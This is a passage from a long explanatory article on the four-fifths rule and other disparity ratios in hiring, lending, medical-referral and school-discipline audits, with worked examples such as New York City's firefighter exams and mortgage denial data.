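| After an interview | 50 | 36 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The hiring process as a whole fails the four-fifths rule even though each of its three steps passes. Over those steps, the difference in selection rates shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1.4. A vendor that audits only its résumé screener can truthfully report a ratio of 0.90, while the employer that uses it can end up with a ratio of 0.72.

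### The guidelines' legal status in late 2026

The federal government is now dismantling the guidelines. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on legal questions told the EEOC that they are unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that liability for unequal results alone, whatever the employer intended, pushes employers into race-based decisions to avoid being sued. (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that deals with employment, and disparate impact is the legal term for a neutral practice that falls more heavily on one group.)

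In its opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel mainly attacks the validation requirements, which list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of study, and separate guidelines about affirmative action. The choice of 0.8 is not central to its argument, but it does object to the step that uses the ratio. It argues that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group, and that an employer often cannot know which group until it has analysed its results by race and sex. It still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

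The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), one of the agencies that share the guidelines, has since removed them from its rules for federal hiring, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Labor Department, another of those agencies, rescinded its regulations for federal contractors effective October 26, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework*. Those regulations included the department's copy of the guidelines, according to HR Daily Advisor.

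The EEOC's own copy matters most to private employers. The agency's July agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts, including the validation framework, from January 2027. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes such dates as only aspirational. Law360 reports that the rescission has gone to the White House for review. The duty to keep records of hiring by race and sex is being handled separately and more slowly. On June 24, two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of that record-keeping until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026).

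Title VII still applies. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and National Law Review points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring cases. Employers mainly lose an official method for defending a test.

The four-fifths threshold has little force in court. Raghavan and Kim recount in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the Supreme Court remarked in 1988 that it had been no more than a rule of thumb for the courts, and several federal appeals courts have since refused to treat it as decisive. Judges more often ask whether a difference is statistically significant, and some also ask whether it is large enough to matter. A ratio below 0.8 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a plaintiff to get past the first stage of a case, and getting past that stage only obliges the employer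 to justify its practice.

### New York City's bias audits

The impact ratio has a stronger legal basis in New York City, where it does not depend on the federal guidelines. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

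The summary gives the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate in the same set of groups. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Readers tend to judge the ratio against 0.8 anyway, because they know that threshold.

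Auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, although the summary must still show its size and selection rate. This threshold doesn't reliably guard against small numbers, because it depends on the group's share of the data and not on how many people it contains. In an audit of 1,000 applicants, a group of 20 stays in. If the tool selects 5% of applicants, that group can expect one selection, and there is a 36% chance that it gets none and its impact ratio is 0. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor may drop a group of 19,999, even though it would have about 1,000 selections and a very reliable ratio.

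A second rule has a larger effect on the published figures. Many tools give each applicant a score and let the employer decide how far down the ranking to go. For these tools, the city replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone in the data. That puts the overall positive rate at about 50%, even if the employer interviews only the top 5%.

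The table shows how much this can matter. It assumes 10,000 applicants from each group and bell-shaped scores, with the groups' underlying averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart.

| Share of all applicants selected | Regular group selected | Protected group selected | Rate difference | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% (the city's scoring rate) | 5,497 | 4,503 | 9.9 points | 0.82 |
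| Top 25% | 2,895 | 2,105 | 7.9 points | 0.73 |
| Top 10% | 1,217 | 783 | 4.3 points | 0.64 |
| Top 5% | 627 | 373 | 2.5 points | 0.60 |
| Top 1% | 132 | 68 | 0.6 points | 0.51 |

With such scores, the ratio falls as the employer selects a smaller share of applicants. The published summary, which uses the median score as the cut-off, would show 0.82, and a reader would probably conclude that the tool passes. For an employer that interviewed only the top 5%, the ratio would be 0.60. Using the median makes ratios easier to compare across tools because it gives every scored tool the same overall positive rate, but few selective employers use that cut-off.

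### What employers have published

Few audits reached the public in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that job applicants are supposed to see. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether their software is covered, and an outsider cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no tool to audit.

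Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. At low selection rates, that would be surprising even if the tools were fair, since chance alone often produces a ratio below 0.8 when an employer selects 5% of a few hundred people. They suggest that employer discretion may explain the high ratios, because an employer that dislikes its results can decide that the law doesn't apply to its tool. The use of scoring rates may also contribute, since a ratio based on who scores above the median is more likely to exceed 0.8, and has less random error, than one based on who got interviews. Either way, the published ratios don't reliably show how hiring tools in general treat different groups.

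Official enforcement has done little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### When a language model ranks the résumés

Researchers can avoid depending on employers by running their own tests. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested language models that turn documents into lists of numbers, which a computer can compare to measure how similar two documents are. They used more than 500 real résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations, and added names associated with black or white men or women to the résumés. They counted the résumés most similar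 to a job description as selected.

White-associated names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the comparisons, and female-associated names in 11.1%. These percentages measure how often a group did significantly better, not how often the models chose its names, and they cannot be converted into impact ratios. Even a tiny but consistent advantage for white-associated names could produce a figure of 100% if the test used enough résumés.

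An impact ratio would show the size of the advantage, but only at one cutoff in the ranking. If the models' similarity scores behaved like those in the table above, a researcher who counted the top 10% as selected would report a ratio of 0.64, and one who counted the top half would report 0.82. Neither choice would be wrong, because the right cutoff is the one a recruiter would use, and a laboratory test doesn't involve a recruiter. Such a test is therefore more informative if it reports the ratio at several cutoffs.

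Comparing each group with the most-selected group becomes a serious problem when an audit counts only the top-ranked résumé, the narrowest selection possible. Suppose a researcher gives a model eight identical résumés under names from eight groups, asks it to pick the best one, and repeats this 1,000 times. An unbiased model would choose each group 125 times on average, but by chance the most-selected group would typically get about 141 wins and the least-selected about 109. That is an impact ratio of 0.77, so the model would typically fail the four-fifths rule despite being unbiased. With 10,000 trials, the typical lowest ratio would rise to about 0.92.

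### Should the four-fifths rule be a fairness test for algorithms?

Raghavan and Kim think that computer scientists have taken the rule out of context. Some vendors cite it as a measure of legal compliance, and some software toolkits apply it to lending, housing and criminal justice as well as to hiring. In research, it has become a constraint on models, which programmers make as accurate as possible while keeping the ratio at or above 0.8.

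One of their objections is about selectivity. They compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The table adds the other measures, assuming the two groups are equal in size.

| | 2% and 1.5% hired | 90% and 73% hired | Which looks worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.81 | The selective employer |
| Elift | 0.86 | 0.90 | The selective employer |
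| Odds ratio | 0.75 | 0.30 | The less selective employer |
| Rejection ratio | 1.01 | 2.70 | The less selective employer |
| Rate difference | 0.5 points | 17 points | The less selective employer |
| Normalized difference | 0.14 | 0.46 | The less selective employer |

The four-fifths rule flags the selective employer and clears the other. For every 1,000 black applicants, the selective employer hires 5 fewer than it would if it hired them at the same rate as white applicants, and the other employer hires 170 fewer. Raghavan and Kim say it is far from obvious that the selective employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity. They do not conclude that the other employer is the greater threat, because that depends on the jobs and the procedures.

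Significance tests also depend on selectivity. Raghavan and Kim note that a gap of a given number of percentage points is easier to detect when selection rates are very low or very high. Reliably detecting a five-point gap takes about 160 people per group if the rates are 0.1% and 5.1%, but nearly 1,600 if they are 50% and 55%. Even so, selective employers can be hard to test because their gaps in percentage points are usually much smaller. Detecting the difference between 2% and 1.5% with the same reliability takes about 10,800 applicants per group, while detecting the difference between 90% and 73% takes about 80.

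Raghavan and Kim's other main concern is that the threshold can become a target. A court applies the ratio to decisions an employer has already made, but a developer can apply it in advance and adjust the tool until it passes. Firms often test a model, they report, then remove the pieces of data that contribute most to the difference between groups, rebuild the model and test it again. This may be a sincere effort to be fair, but it also makes it harder for anyone to bring a legal case. The employer might also choose a cut-off where the groups' selection rates happen to be similar, even though the ranking above it strongly favours one group. If recruiters then start at the top of the list, the passing ratio is little guide to who gets the job.

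A selection ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks the right people. A developer could raise it to 1 by choosing protected applicants at random. Raghavan and Kim want auditors to use the better evidence that is usually available during development, since the training data often record how people turned out.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) also argue, in *The Four-Fifths Rule is Not Disparate Impact*, that the four-fifths threshold is one small part of a body of law in which employers can justify their practices and plaintiffs can propose alternatives. Computer scientists took it out of that legal context, named the resulting metric "disparate impact" and built it into popular fairness toolkits. A programmer may then mistake passing this numerical test for meeting a legal standard.

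The Justice Department's lawyers and these academic critics both worry that people have an incentive to adjust the numbers instead of improving the hiring procedure. The lawyers fear that employers will adjust their hiring by race to avoid trouble, and the academics fear that developers will adjust their models to look fair without becoming fairer. But the lawyers conclude that unequal results should rarely create liability, whereas Raghavan and Kim want closer examination of the tools.

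There is still a reasonable case for using the rule as a simple first screen, which is close to what the agencies intended in 1978. It needs only four counts and basic arithmetic. An outsider can check it without seeing the software or waiting years to learn who did the job well. Unlike a significance test, it does not flag a trivial difference merely because the sample is very large.

How well the screen works depends on what happens after a tool fails it. If a failure prompts someone to look at the counts, check for chance and ask how the tool ranks people, then frequent false alarms at low selection rates are tolerable, because the same screen catches real disparities that a significance test would miss in a small sample. False alarms are much harder to defend if a failure triggers an expensive validation study or a public accusation. A passing result deserves more suspicion when the audit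 calculates it at a cutoff in the middle of the ranking but the employer hires from the top.

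## What happens in audits where most people get the favourable decision?

When most people pass the test, get the loan or escape investigation, a wide gap between groups can still satisfy the four-fifths rule, because each percentage point of difference lowers the impact ratio only slightly. A selective employer, by contrast, can fail the rule over a gap of half a percentage point. The rejection ratio and the odds ratio do show the disparity when favourable decisions are common, but they are easy to misread in other ways.

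### A firefighter test that passed the four-fifths rule

From 1999 to 2007, New York City used two written multiple-choice tests to choose recruits for its fire academy. The federal government sued, and the Vulcan Society, an association of black firefighters, joined the case. Judge Garaufis (2009), in *United States of America v. City of New York*, ruled that the City's use of both tests broke federal law on job discrimination. The ruling gives these counts, from which the ratios follow:

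| | Exam 7029 (1999–2002) | Exam 2043 (2002–2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Black candidates who passed | 1,054 of 1,749 (60.3%) | 1,190 of 1,393 (85.4%) |
| White candidates who passed | 11,613 of 12,915 (89.9%) | 13,495 of 13,877 (97.2%) |
| Rate difference | 29.7 points | 11.8 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Rejection ratio | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Odds ratio | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The first test fails the four-fifths rule and the second passes it comfortably. But black candidates failed the second test more than five times as often as white candidates did, a worse rejection ratio than on the first. The odds ratio is the same for both. If scores followed bell curves, the underlying gap was 1.02 standard deviations on the first test and 0.86 on the second, a modest improvement. (The tests had different questions, candidates and pass marks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an easier pass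 mark.)

Hispanic candidates had pass rates of 76.7% and 92.8% on the two tests. Their impact ratios of 0.85 and 0.95 both satisfy the rule, although Hispanic candidates failed the tests 2.3 and 2.6 times as often as white candidates.

The City asked the court to rely on the four-fifths rule alone. Under that rule, the second test's pass mark would have been acceptable for both groups and the first test's for Hispanic candidates, but the City's practice of hiring in rank order of scores would not. The City argued that significance tests had found a disparity only because thousands of people sat the exams. Garaufis replied that the City "has it backwards", because a large sample makes chance a less plausible explanation. The black-white gap on the second test was 21.8 standard deviations from the gap expected by chance, and courts in that circuit usually look for two or three. Bernard Siskin,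 the government's expert, repeated the calculation with samples 90% smaller, and the gaps in pass rates were still significant.

The City had some reason to worry, since a large enough sample can make a trivial gap statistically significant. Garaufis therefore also considered how many people the gap affected. Siskin estimated that 165 more black candidates would have passed the second test without the disparity, which matches the result of applying the white pass rate of 97.2% to the 1,393 black candidates. Joel Wiesen, the Vulcan Society's expert, estimated 150, which matches the result of applying the two groups' combined pass rate of 96.2%. The impact ratio and elift differ by the same choice of baseline.

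Siskin's 165 candidates were 81% of the 203 black candidates who failed. That percentage comes almost directly from the rejection ratio:

share of failures above the regular group's rate = 1 − 1 / rejection ratio = 1 − 1 / 5.3 ≈ 0.81

A rejection ratio of 5.3 means that about four in five of the black candidates who failed would have passed if black candidates had failed at the same rate as white candidates. Readers can't infer this from the impact ratio of 0.88 alone.

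The City also objected that these calculations assume the groups are equally able. Garaufis answered that an employer who believes they are not must show that its test measures the abilities the job requires, and that the City had not shown this.

### The pass mark that nobody used

Candidates who passed the second test went on to a physical test. The City then ranked them by their combined scores, plus any bonus points, and hired from the top. It never reached the bottom of the list, so passing the second test was not enough to be hired. Siskin counted the candidates the City never reached as having "effectively failed" and calculated new pass rates.

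| Exam 2043 | Official pass mark | Effective pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black candidates | 85.4% | 41.5% |
| White candidates | 97.2% | 70.3% |
| Rate difference | 11.8 points | 28.8 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Rejection ratio | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Odds ratio | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The test fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin at the cut-off that decided who could get a job. The rejection ratio is much lower there than at the official pass mark, so an auditor who looked only at that ratio would think the pass mark was the bigger problem. But Siskin estimated that the pass mark accounted for 30 lost appointments of black firefighters and low places on the list for another 42.

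The City's next test, given in January 2007, had an even easier pass mark. According to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York in *United States of America v. City of New York*, about 21,983 people completed the test, of whom 21,235 passed and 748 failed. An impact ratio can fall below 0.8 only if more than a fifth of the protected group fails. The pass mark therefore could not have violated the four-fifths rule for any group of 3,740 or more candidates, even if all 748 failures had come from that group. An audit of the pass mark alone could have found almost no disparity, although the City again ranked the candidates who passed.

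### How an odds ratio became "40% less likely"

In cardiac catheterization, a doctor guides a thin tube into the heart's blood vessels, often to look for blockages. Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, tested whether a patient's race and sex influence doctors' decisions to recommend it. They showed 720 doctors at two medical conferences a video of an actor describing chest pain. Eight actors, one for each combination of race, sex and age (55 or 70), wore identical gowns and followed the same scripts. The researchers also varied the type of pain, risk factors and stress test result, for 144 versions in all.

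The doctors referred 90.6% of white patients and 84.7% of black patients. The rates for men and women were the same two numbers.

| | Black patients compared with white patients | Black women compared with white men |
|---|---|---|
| Regular group referred | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Protected group referred | 84.7% | 78.8% |
| Rate difference | 5.9 points | 11.8 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Rejection ratio | 1.6 | 2.3 |
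| Odds ratio | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The study's abstract reported odds ratios, rounded to 0.6 and 0.4, without the referral rates. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that black people and women with chest pain were "40% less likely" to get a referral. The correct figure was 7%. An article for health professionals, *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999), made the same mistake, reporting that black patients received 60% of the referrals that white patients did, and that black women received 40% of those given to white men. The true percentages were 93% and 87%.

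Anyone who knows the regular group's rate can convert an odds ratio back into a ratio of rates. The protected group's odds are the odds ratio times *r* / (1 − *r*). Turning those odds into a rate gives

*p* = odds ratio × *r* / (1 − *r* + *r* × odds ratio)

and dividing by *r* gives

impact ratio = odds ratio / (1 − *r* + *r* × odds ratio)

The table applies this to an odds ratio of 0.6.

| Regular group's rate | 5% | 50% | 90.6% | 99% |
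|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio when the odds ratio is 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The phrase "40% less likely" would have been nearly right if doctors had referred only one patient in twenty. (The table gives 0.94 at the study's rate because the published odds ratio was rounded.) Knol and colleagues caution that the conversion is slightly inaccurate when a statistical model has adjusted the odds ratio for other factors.

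They also reviewed 193 clinical trials with a yes-or-no main outcome, published in five leading medical journals in 2008. Of these, 24 reported an odds ratio for that outcome, and none warned readers against treating it as a ratio of rates. In one trial of breathing support for very premature babies, 89.0% of one subgroup and 94.3% of its comparison group died or still needed support after four weeks. The odds ratio was 0.49, which a reader could take for a halving of the risk, but the ratio of rates was 0.94.

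### What the correction changed

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published a critique of the catheterization study in the same journal five months later. According to Dartmouth Medicine's *Race in cardiac care*, the journal's editors took responsibility for the media's overinterpretation and said they should not have allowed odds ratios in the abstract.

The critique also showed that the headline comparison hid where the gap was. White men, white women and black men all had a referral rate of 90.6%, and only black women had a lower one, at 78.8%. "Black patients" and "women" had identical results because each group's rate, 84.7%, was the average of those two figures.

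Woloshin added that the difference was largely due to one actress, who played the older black woman. Only about 90 doctors saw each actor, and no two actors shared the same combination of race, sex and age, so the study can't fully separate the effect of being an older black woman from the effect of her performance. Schwartz and colleagues still thought the result for black women deserved further examination.

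Replacing 40% with 7% fixes the arithmetic, but the impact ratio behind the 7% cannot fall far when most patients are referred. With groups of equal size and 88% of all patients referred, it could not have fallen below 0.75 even if every patient without a referral had been black. Comparing how often patients were not referred gives a much larger disparity without misusing the odds ratio. Doctors withheld a referral from 15.3% of black patients and 9.4% of white ones, so black patients were 63% more likely to go without. Black women went without a referral at more than twice the rate of white men.

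How alarming that number is depends on how harmful it is to miss a referral. Schwartz and colleagues considered the overall referral rate "implausibly high" and pointed out that catheterization carries risks. If doctors were recommending the procedure too readily, some patients were better off without it. In that case, a referral is not clearly the favourable decision, and an audit has to settle that before its ratios can be interpreted.

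### Twenty years of mortgage denials

US lenders report their mortgage decisions to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The National Consumer Law Center's *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race, Ethnicity, Sex, and National Origin* (2025) lists denial rates from 2004 onwards. The table counts everyone lenders did not deny as approved, although some of them withdrew. The last row shows the underlying gap that bell curves would imply.

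| | 2004 | 2008 | 2017 | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants denied | 36.5% | 49.4% | 30.3% | 27.4% |
| White applicants denied | 20.1% | 26.6% | 15.8% | 14.0% |
| Rate difference | 16.4 points | 22.8 points | 14.5 points | 13.4 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Rejection ratio | 1.82 | 1.86 | 1.92 | 1.96 |
| Odds ratio | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Probit difference | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

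Between the first and last columns, the impact ratio for black applicants improved, rising above the four-fifths line, but the rejection ratio got worse. The odds ratio and the probit difference barely changed. This is Scanlan's pattern, in which the ratio between groups tends to be larger for a rarer outcome. If the underlying gap had stayed where it was in 2004, the fall in white denials to 14.0% would by itself have raised the rejection ratio to about 1.99, slightly above the actual figure.

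During the financial crisis, by contrast, the gap itself widened. Lenders became stricter between 2004 and 2008, which alone should have reduced the rejection ratio to about 1.68, but it rose to 1.86 and every other measure worsened too. The rates don't show whether the cause was the applicants' finances, the kinds of loan they wanted or the lenders' conduct.

A rising rejection ratio can reflect a real widening of the gap between groups, so auditors should check before dismissing it as arithmetic. Lenders denied 26.0% of Hispanic applicants in 2004 and 20.1% at the end of the series, while the rejection ratio relative to white applicants rose from 1.29 to 1.44. If the underlying gap had stayed constant, the ratio would have risen only to about 1.34. The general fall in denials therefore explains about a third of the increase, and a wider underlying gap explains the rest. The impact ratio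 was 0.93 in both years, so it does not show this widening.

The type of loan also matters. *Black and Hispanic First-Lien Borrowers Face More Denials* (Burden, 2021) reports denial rates of 17.2% for black and 6.1% for non-Hispanic white applicants for first-lien mortgages, the main loans on a property. The impact ratio is 0.88 and the odds ratio is 0.31. The rejection ratio is 2.8, far above any in the table, partly because lenders turned down so few white applicants.

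### Do looser lending standards make a bank look worse?

In *Misunderstanding of Statistics Leads to Misguided Law Enforcement Policies*, published in Amstat News, Scanlan argues that US regulators have been punishing lenders for following their advice. Minority applicants' much higher rejection rates caused public concern in the 1990s, and in 1994 the agencies that monitor fair lending announced that lenders could be liable for needlessly strict criteria that disqualified more minority applicants. Relaxing criteria tends to bring approval rates closer together in relative terms, but it also tends to increase the ratio between denial rates as denials become rarer. Regulators went on comparing denial rates, so, according to Scanlan, the lenders who had responded most fully looked the most discriminatory.

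He extends the argument to the Justice Department's settlements with Countrywide ($335 million) and Wells Fargo ($175 million) over claims that minority borrowers too often received expensive subprime loans. If a lender gives fewer people subprime loans, as the department urged in its complaints, the ratio between the groups' subprime rates will tend to grow.

The mechanism is sound if lenders apply something like a cut-off, and there is evidence that they do. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* (Garcia and Garriga, 2026) covers more than 30 million applications for home purchase loans from 2018 to 2024. Denial rates jump by 15 to 17 percentage points where an applicant's debt payments reach 50% of income. Lending therefore fits Scanlan's model better than arrests do, and critics have faulted him for applying it to arrests. The cut-off can also affect more people without any lender changing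 it. When interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023, monthly payments took up more of applicants' incomes, and the overall denial rate rose from 12.2% to 15.7%.

It doesn't follow that the ratio of denials always picks out the wrong lender. In American Banker's *Regulators Need Schooling on Measuring Lending Bias*, Scanlan gives two pairs of approval rates that differ in their underlying gap:

| | 70% and 60% approved | 98% and 95% approved |
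|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Rejection ratio | 1.33 | 2.50 |
| Odds ratio | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Probit difference | 0.27 | 0.41 |

By Scanlan's preferred measure, the more generous lender has the larger disparity. The rejection ratio gives the same order, but the impact ratio reverses it. Scanlan recommends neither ratio, but a regulator who had switched from denials to approvals because of his argument would have investigated the less generous lender first.

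A regulator also has reason to watch denials, however applicants' scores are distributed, because the people refused a loan bear the harm. The rejection ratio compares how often each group is refused. If two lenders deny similar shares of applicants overall, Scanlan's objection is much weaker, because the cut-off is in roughly the same place for both.

Comparing applicants with similar finances gives a better indication of how lenders treat people. After controlling for the lender and the applicant's finances, Garcia and Garriga still find a gap of 7.8 percentage points between black and white applicants' chances of denial. The characteristics they observe explain at most 41% of the racial gap. The remaining gap is harder to attribute to the overall denial rate than a raw ratio is, but it doesn't prove discrimination, because the public records omit information that lenders see, such as credit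 scores.

The denial rate also varies by source. In *A Stagnant Mortgage Market*, Richardson (2026) puts it at about 7% for home purchase applications throughout 2021 to 2025, roughly half of what Garcia and Garriga find over much of the same period. The two analyses evidently count applications or loans differently, so an auditor who took one group's rate from the first and the other group's from the second could get a distorted ratio.

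The 2025 lending figures will need the same care. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC, 2026) has published individual loan records for that year from 4,782 institutions. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside the CFPB* (2026), denial rates fell in 2025 for most mortgage products. That fall alone may well have raised the rejection ratios for those products. The newsletter also reports that consumer groups are suing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau over a new equal credit rule that they call a drastic turn from decades of interpretation and enforcement.

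### When a system flags only a few people

Schools suspend a minority of their pupils, and welfare agencies investigate a small share of claimants for fraud. The favourable decision in such cases is not to suspend or investigate, and nearly everyone gets it.

Scanlan makes the same argument about school discipline as about lending. The Education Department had reported large racial differences in suspension rates, and officials blamed "zero tolerance" policies and called for milder ones. Scanlan predicts that milder rules will increase the ratio between the groups' suspension rates and draw federal investigators to the schools that relaxed their rules the most.

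Whether that happens in a given district depends, as in Schield's examples, on how much each group's rate falls:

new rejection ratio = old rejection ratio × (1 − protected group's cut) / (1 − regular group's cut)

Suppose a district suspends 12% of protected pupils and 2% of the others, then cuts the first rate by 25%, to 9%, and the second by 40%, to 1.2%. The rejection ratio rises from 6 to 7.5 and the odds ratio falls from 0.15 to 0.12, so both show a larger disparity. The impact ratio rises from 0.90 to 0.92, which shows a smaller one. For every 1,000 pupils in each group, the district suspends 30 fewer protected pupils and 8 fewer others.

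A newspaper could report that the disparity had grown by a quarter, and the district could reply that protected pupils had gained the most. In the bell-curve model, a milder cut-off alone would have raised the rejection ratio to about 7.0, so most of the increase is what Scanlan would expect. The rest suggests that the new rules helped protected pupils somewhat less than a simple change of cut-off would have.

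The same problem arises in fraud detection, where rates are much lower. A hypothetical welfare agency has 10,000 claimants in each group. A model gives every claimant a risk score, and the agency investigates those with the highest scores. Each group's scores follow a bell curve, the group averages differ by 0.27 standard deviations, and only the number of investigators changes.

| | Large programme | Medium programme | Small programme |
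|---|---|---|---|
| Regular group flagged | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Protected group flagged | 1,565 (15.6%) | 200 (2%) | 24 (0.24%) |
| Extra protected people flagged | 565 | 100 | 14 |
| Impact ratio | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Rejection ratio | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Odds ratio | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

All three programmes easily pass the four-fifths rule. The rejection ratio does detect the disparity. However, it makes the small programme look worst, even though the large one puts 40 times as many extra people from the protected group under investigation.

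The agency could also bring all three ratios to 1 in the medium programme by investigating another 100 people from the regular group at random, but just as many protected claimants would still be investigated. An auditor would need the counts to tell whether the disparity disappeared because the agency investigated fewer people from the protected group or more from the regular group.

In the small programme, the rejection ratio is also subject to chance: with 24 flags against 10, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 5.0. The impact ratio of 0.999 looks far more precise, but only because almost nobody in either group is flagged.

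## Which figures should an audit report?

If every application has a 3% chance of success, an applicant needs about 33 applications on average to get one job. At 1%, the average is 100. The two rates differ by only two percentage points, but the second applicant needs three times as many applications. Rates of 51% and 49% also differ by two points, but the averages are 1.96 and 2.04 applications. The average is 1 divided by the selection rate, so the impact ratio correctly compares how many applications two groups need, whether selection is rare or common.

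An audit that dropped ratios altogether, as Žliobaitė recommends, would therefore lose something applicants care about. But no single ratio does every job.

### A defence of ratios for rare outcomes

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) measures disparity as a ratio of costs, where a cost is anything undesirable, such as a wrong prediction. If the cost is being rejected, this measure is the rejection ratio.

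Than makes the familiar argument that a difference doesn't show how large the rates are. The difference can also shrink while the relative disparity grows. Suppose a new model cuts one group's error rate from 20% to 10% and the other's from 10% to 4%. The difference falls from 10 points to 6, but the ratio rises from 2 to 2.5.

Than adds that ratios fit legal standards such as the four-fifths rule, and that a ratio of 1.5 means 50% more at any scale. Both points hold only for the outcome the auditor chooses to count. Rejection rates of 75% and 60% have a ratio of 1.25, the inverse of the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, but the matching selection rates of 25% and 40% have an impact ratio of 0.63.

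Estimating ratios of rare outcomes also takes a lot of data. According to Than, the number of examples needed to control such a ratio grows with 1 divided by the smaller of the two groups' costs, so a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as much data. This is consistent with the standard error of a ratio, which depends mainly on the number of rare outcomes.

Than also argues for a much steeper price. To keep the ratio from exploding when its divisor is close to zero, Than sets a floor, *c*, and divides by *c* whenever the group's cost is lower than that. If this group makes up a share *s* of the population, then for data chosen to be as hard as possible for the learner,

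expected cost ≥ (1 − *s*) × *c* / 4

Than then lowers the floor slowly as the number of training examples, *n*, grows, for instance as 1 / ln *n*. If the group is half the population, the right-hand side falls to 1% at about 270,000 examples and to 0.5% at about 70 billion.

This exponential growth reflects how hard it is to learn when the data can follow any pattern at all, rather than an effect of using ratios. The expected cost on the left doesn't depend on *c*, and the inequality holds for every *c* up to 1. Setting *c* to 1 gives a worst-case cost of at least 12.5% however many examples there are, even for a learner that ignores fairness.

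It is useful to report both the gap and the ratio between groups' rates, as *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that interpret both images and text, does. In its healthcare test, the model InternVL3 gave adverse outcomes in 0.9% of cases for black people and 0.1% for Asian people, a ratio of 9.0 but a gap of only 0.8 percentage points. LLaMA-3.2-Vision had a gap of 11.8 points between men and women but a ratio of only 1.3, so its adverse outcome rates must have been very roughly 40% and 50%.

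A floor of 1% would change the ratio of 9.0 to 0.9, which no longer signals a disadvantage, while a floor of 0.1% would leave it at 9.0. An auditor has to choose the floor by judging how rare a harm must be before it stops mattering, which can't be settled mathematically. That threshold will be different for a missed heart attack than for a rejected newsletter subscription.

### Estimating the ratio of rejections

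In discrimination cases, statisticians often test whether the difference between two rates could be due to chance, then use the observed ratio to judge whether the difference is large enough to matter. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) argues for estimating the ratio and putting a confidence interval around it. Housing cases usually concern refusals, so the ratio used is the rejection ratio, and the customary threshold is 1.25.

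In the paper's example, a policy rejects 60% of 200 protected people and 48% of 257 others, a ratio of exactly 1.25. The 95% interval for the difference starts at 2.9 percentage points, so the difference is significant and the data are good evidence of some disparity. They are poor evidence that the ratio reaches 1.25, because the interval for the ratio starts at 1.04. A test of the difference can't reveal this, because it only checks whether the ratio is 1. A court relying on that test might conclude that the plaintiff has shown a large disparity as well as a real one.

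According to the paper, auditors sometimes also need the difference between groups' rates, because it can be small when the ratio is large and large when the ratio is small.

The US Labor Department used both the ratio and the difference in its 2020 guidelines for federal contractors, which the paper describes. For selection rates, an impact ratio between 0.7 and 0.8 made a finding of practical significance "likely", and a ratio below 0.7 made it "very likely". The department added a second scale for the rate difference, mainly for employers with low selection rates. A gap of 2 percentage points or less made action unlikely, and a gap above 5 points made it very likely.

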